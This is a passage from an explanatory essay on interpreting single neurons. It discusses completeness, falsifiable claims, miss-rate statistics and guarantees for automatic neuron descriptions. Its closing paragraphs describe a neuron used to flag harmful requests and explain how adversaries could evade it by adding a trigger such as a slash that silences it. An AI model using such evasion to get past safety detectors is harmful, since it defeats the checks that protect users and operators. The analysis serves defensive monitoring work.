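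Building an artificial neuron by hand is the most demanding of the five standards. A phrase such as "curves in this orientation" can leave doubtful cases open, but a hand-built neuron outputs a number for every input, so its builders must predict every case in which the natural neuron stays silent. The drawn curves included orientations that each natural neuron does not respond to, and the artificial neurons had to stay silent for those too. The researchers therefore understood enough of the mechanism to reproduce both firing and silence as a curve's radius and orientation change.

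Agreement between the natural and artificial neurons on drawn curves is weaker evidence that they agree on photographs, which also vary in texture, shading and clutter. If a fine grid behind a curve silenced the natural neuron but not the artificial one, tests using curves on a plain background would not show the difference. The match was also approximate, and small errors matter most near the threshold, where they can change whether a neuron fires.

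A replacement can also match the original's outputs but compute them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the activations at each layer match as well. For example, two networks might produce the same outputs and both have a "dates" neuron that is silent on dates in quotations, but for different reasons. In one, the quotation inhibits the neuron. In the other, quotation marks stop an earlier layer from recognizing the month, so the neuron gets no excitation. The builders of the curve network started from InceptionV1's weights, so they had better reason to expect the steps to match than if they had only imitated its outputs.

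Few neurons will ever get this treatment, because it takes far more work than an automatic description.

### Stating a claim that could turn out false

The curve researchers could test their claims because the claims were specific. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that much of the field does not make specific, testable claims. They think it relies too heavily on intuition and striking pictures, which can make people feel that they understand a network even when they don't.

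They show how to improve a hypothesis by writing four versions of it. The weakest is that neurons selective for particular features are the foundation of how networks function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is too vague. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding them would prove little. The next predicts that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, which predicts that removing a curve direction spread across many neurons would do more damage than removing single neurons.

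Researchers can also write down predictions about a neuron's silence before testing them. "This neuron represents dates" is hard to refute, because anyone who finds a date on which the neuron stays silent can say that the date wasn't typical. It is easier to refute the claim that the neuron fires on at least 90% of dates in news text but on at most 10% of those directly after a slash, and that replacing the slash with a space makes it fire. If the neuron stays silent after the replacement, the claim is wrong, and the rival idea that dates in numerals fail to excite the neuron becomes more likely.

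Leavitt and Morcos also warn that removing a neuron from a trained network shows only what happens to a network that learned with it present. In a separate study, they trained networks with a penalty on neurons' selective responses to particular classes. The networks largely did not need such neurons, and some performed better without them. They also cite a finding that removing a well-known neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative barely affected the network's ability to judge sentiment. A correct and complete account of when a neuron fires could therefore still reveal little about how the network does its task.

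### Five color units that met three criteria

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* requires an explanation of a unit to be complete, falsifiable and relevant. Researchers had long reported units that respond to color, but had not held their explanations to several explicit criteria at once. The study removed units to measure their causal effect, tested them on controlled synthetic images and categorized natural images, and altered the inputs directly. It validated five units across ResNet50 and the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32.

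Some of these color units have inhibitory or bimodal selectivity for parts of the color spectrum instead of the usual excitatory kind. Researchers explaining an inhibitory color unit have to identify which colors lower its activation, so their explanation partly covers what keeps the unit from firing.

Five units are enough to show that a single neuron can be rigorously understood, which some skeptics doubt. They don't show how often such attempts succeed, because that depends on how many candidates failed. Color is also unusually easy to study, because a researcher can produce any hue exactly and can change the hue of a photograph without changing the shapes in it. The harmfulness of a request is harder to study, because nobody can remove it without changing the request in other ways.

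### How many tests without a miss are enough

Criteria such as completeness raise a practical question: after how many successful tests may a researcher stop looking for silent matches? Let m be the neuron's true miss rate, which is 1 minus its sensitivity. The chance of seeing no silent match in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

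m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Tests without a silent match | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the features that Tian and colleagues tested on ten new texts each. A feature that fired on all ten could still miss a quarter of such texts. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one silent match and about 6.3/n with two, so a feature that misses once in 60 tests could still have a miss rate of up to about 8%.

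The bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of the dates in news text follow a slash, and a preceding slash always silences the neuron. A sample of 60 dates has a 55% chance of including none that follow a slash. The researcher may then see no misses and correctly report a miss rate below 5% for news text. In a folder of file names where every date follows a slash, the neuron would miss every date.

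The tests must also be independent. Sixty sentences that a language model writes from one template may provide little more information than a few would, because whatever silences the neuron in one will probably silence it in the rest.

Each time a researcher revises a description and tests it again, a flawed description has another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 descriptions, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests each on 60 new inputs. Each has less than a 5% chance of passing without a miss, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 61%. The researcher should therefore test the chosen description again on inputs not used to choose it.

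### Guarantees for choosing a description

Automatic methods may compare a neuron with thousands of candidate concepts, which makes it more likely that one will match well by chance. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) observed that this search resembles ordinary machine learning in reverse, because it looks for a concept that matches part of a network, while training looks for a network that matches a human concept. This similarity let Yan and colleagues apply existing mathematical bounds on how far a model's performance on a sample can differ from its performance in general.

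If the list contains |C| concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no concept's measured score is further from its true score than a margin r. For sensitivity, which they call recall, their result gives

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2k) ),

where k is the number of test inputs that fit the concept. With 60 such inputs, a single candidate and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.18. This is looser than the 3/n rule, which applies only when there were no misses. With 1,000 candidates, the margin grows to 0.30. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,100 fitting inputs, and if only one input in a thousand fits the concept, a random sample would need about 2.1 million inputs to supply them.

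In their simulations, too, sensitivity was one of the hardest scores to estimate for a rare concept, and accuracy was the easiest. But as the "dates" neuron showed, accuracy barely drops when a neuron stays silent on inputs that match a rare concept. A guarantee that the measured accuracy is close to the true one therefore gives little information about how often the neuron misses those inputs.

The theory also guarantees that the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best one on the list. If the list contains "dates" but not "dates without a slash", "dates" may well be the best available, and the guarantee will hold even though the neuron stays silent on many dates.

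Yan and colleagues offer a second way to test whether a description depends on the particular sample. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one, picking inputs at random with replacement, and run the method on each. They report the smallest set of most frequent answers that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. On neurons of ResNet-50, one older method gave fairly stable and concrete answers, while CLIP-Dissect's answers were more varied and abstract. A stable answer is less likely to be due to chance, but all 100 datasets contain only inputs from the original. If the original has no dates after a slash, the new datasets won't have any either, and the description "dates" will look stable.

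### Going on without a negative account

A researcher who has tried all this and still doesn't know why the neuron is silent on some dates has four reasonable options.

Narrowing a neuron's description works best when the exceptions follow a rule that researchers can state in advance. For example, they can narrow "dates" to "dates outside file names" and test the smaller claim on new inputs. If the exceptions are scattered, the narrowed description just lists known failures and doesn't help predict the next one.

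The researcher can also publish the broader description as partial and report its sensitivity. For the "dates" neuron, the researcher might report that it fired on 60 of 100 dates from news text (a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.69), that dates account for 75% of its firings, that the threshold was zero, and that quotation marks and slashes turned out not to be the cause of its silence. With only the label "dates", readers would not know how far to rely on the description, and the next researcher might test quotation marks and slashes again.

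The neuron may be the wrong thing to explain, and another unit might behave more regularly. Or the researcher may stop because the explanation is already good enough for its purpose.

### Neurons or other units

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier, with its most important principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The components did better on two measures of completeness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does), and participants in a user study found them significantly more interpretable. Dey, Taylor and colleagues conclude that neurons are a poor choice of unit for interpretation because AlexNet spreads its representations over many of them. *Identifying Interpretable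 Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) likewise reports evidence consistent with superposition, both in image networks and in the visual cortex.

Studying principal components instead of neurons also changes the question a researcher can ask. A principal component has no activation function, so its value can be positive or negative and no threshold separates firing from silence. A researcher can ask why the value is low on a particular date, but not what kept the component from firing. The network still applies its activation function to neurons, though, so anyone who wants to know why a signal went no further has to examine the neurons.

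Lad and colleagues argue that studies that test only hundreds or thousands of stimuli may underestimate how interpretable single neurons are, because they can miss the stimuli that activate a neuron most strongly.

The strongest recent evidence for using neurons as units of analysis comes from language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a behavior of Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They replaced the activations of all units outside the chosen set with averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons gave a nearly perfect result, as did a similar number of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the whole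 layer, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. The task required about 100 times as many of those mixed units.

Their method for choosing neurons can take silence into account, but only when sentences come in pairs. It multiplies the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences by the slope of the model's preference with respect to that neuron's activation. A neuron that is silent on "The parents" and fires on "The parent" can therefore score highly. For a prompt without a partner, the method uses the activation itself in place of the difference, so a silent neuron scores zero and is not chosen, however important its silence was.

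Both sides may be right about the networks they studied. AlexNet and Llama are very different networks, and one comparison was with principal components while the other was with SAE features. A small set of neurons also isn't necessarily one that people can describe, and Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Neither result shows which kind of unit has fewer silent matches. But the work by Arora and colleagues does remove one reason for leaving neurons aside when studying silence in a language model.

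### When a partial explanation is enough

In the same study, a partial explanation proved useful. For 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers picked out a single neuron that an automatic description linked to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By scaling this neuron's activation, they switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. They did not need to know which mentions of capitals fail to activate the neuron.

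Many uses of neuron descriptions don't require complete ones. Someone who searches hundreds of thousands of neurons for a lead can tolerate descriptions that miss cases, because later experiments will test what the search finds. A single firing that reveals an unwanted bias is enough to start an investigation. Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that a neuron family's main function is usually this easy to see. If a project needs only the main function, months of further work would be hard to justify.

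This argument fails when people use a neuron as a detector and treat its silence as evidence that something is absent. Yan and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its X-rays. They worry that doctors would misread its firing. Its silence would be just as misleading, because the neuron might stay silent on another hospital's X-ray however opaque the lungs were.

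A low average miss rate may not be good enough for a detector either. Suppose a company uses a neuron to flag harmful requests, and the neuron has had no misses in 60 tests. Its true miss rate could still be nearly 5%, or close to 500 misses in 10,000 harmful requests. A second detector would help a great deal if it missed different requests, but much less if the same thing silenced both.

The estimate also assumes that future requests will resemble the test inputs, but people who want to evade the detector will try to make sure they don't. If a slash silences the neuron, anyone who discovers this can put a slash in every request, and the miss rate will rise to 100% without any change in the neuron. An operator who knows about the slash can remove slashes from a copy of each request before checking it, but one who knows only that the neuron's sensitivity is at least 95% would not know what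 to remove.
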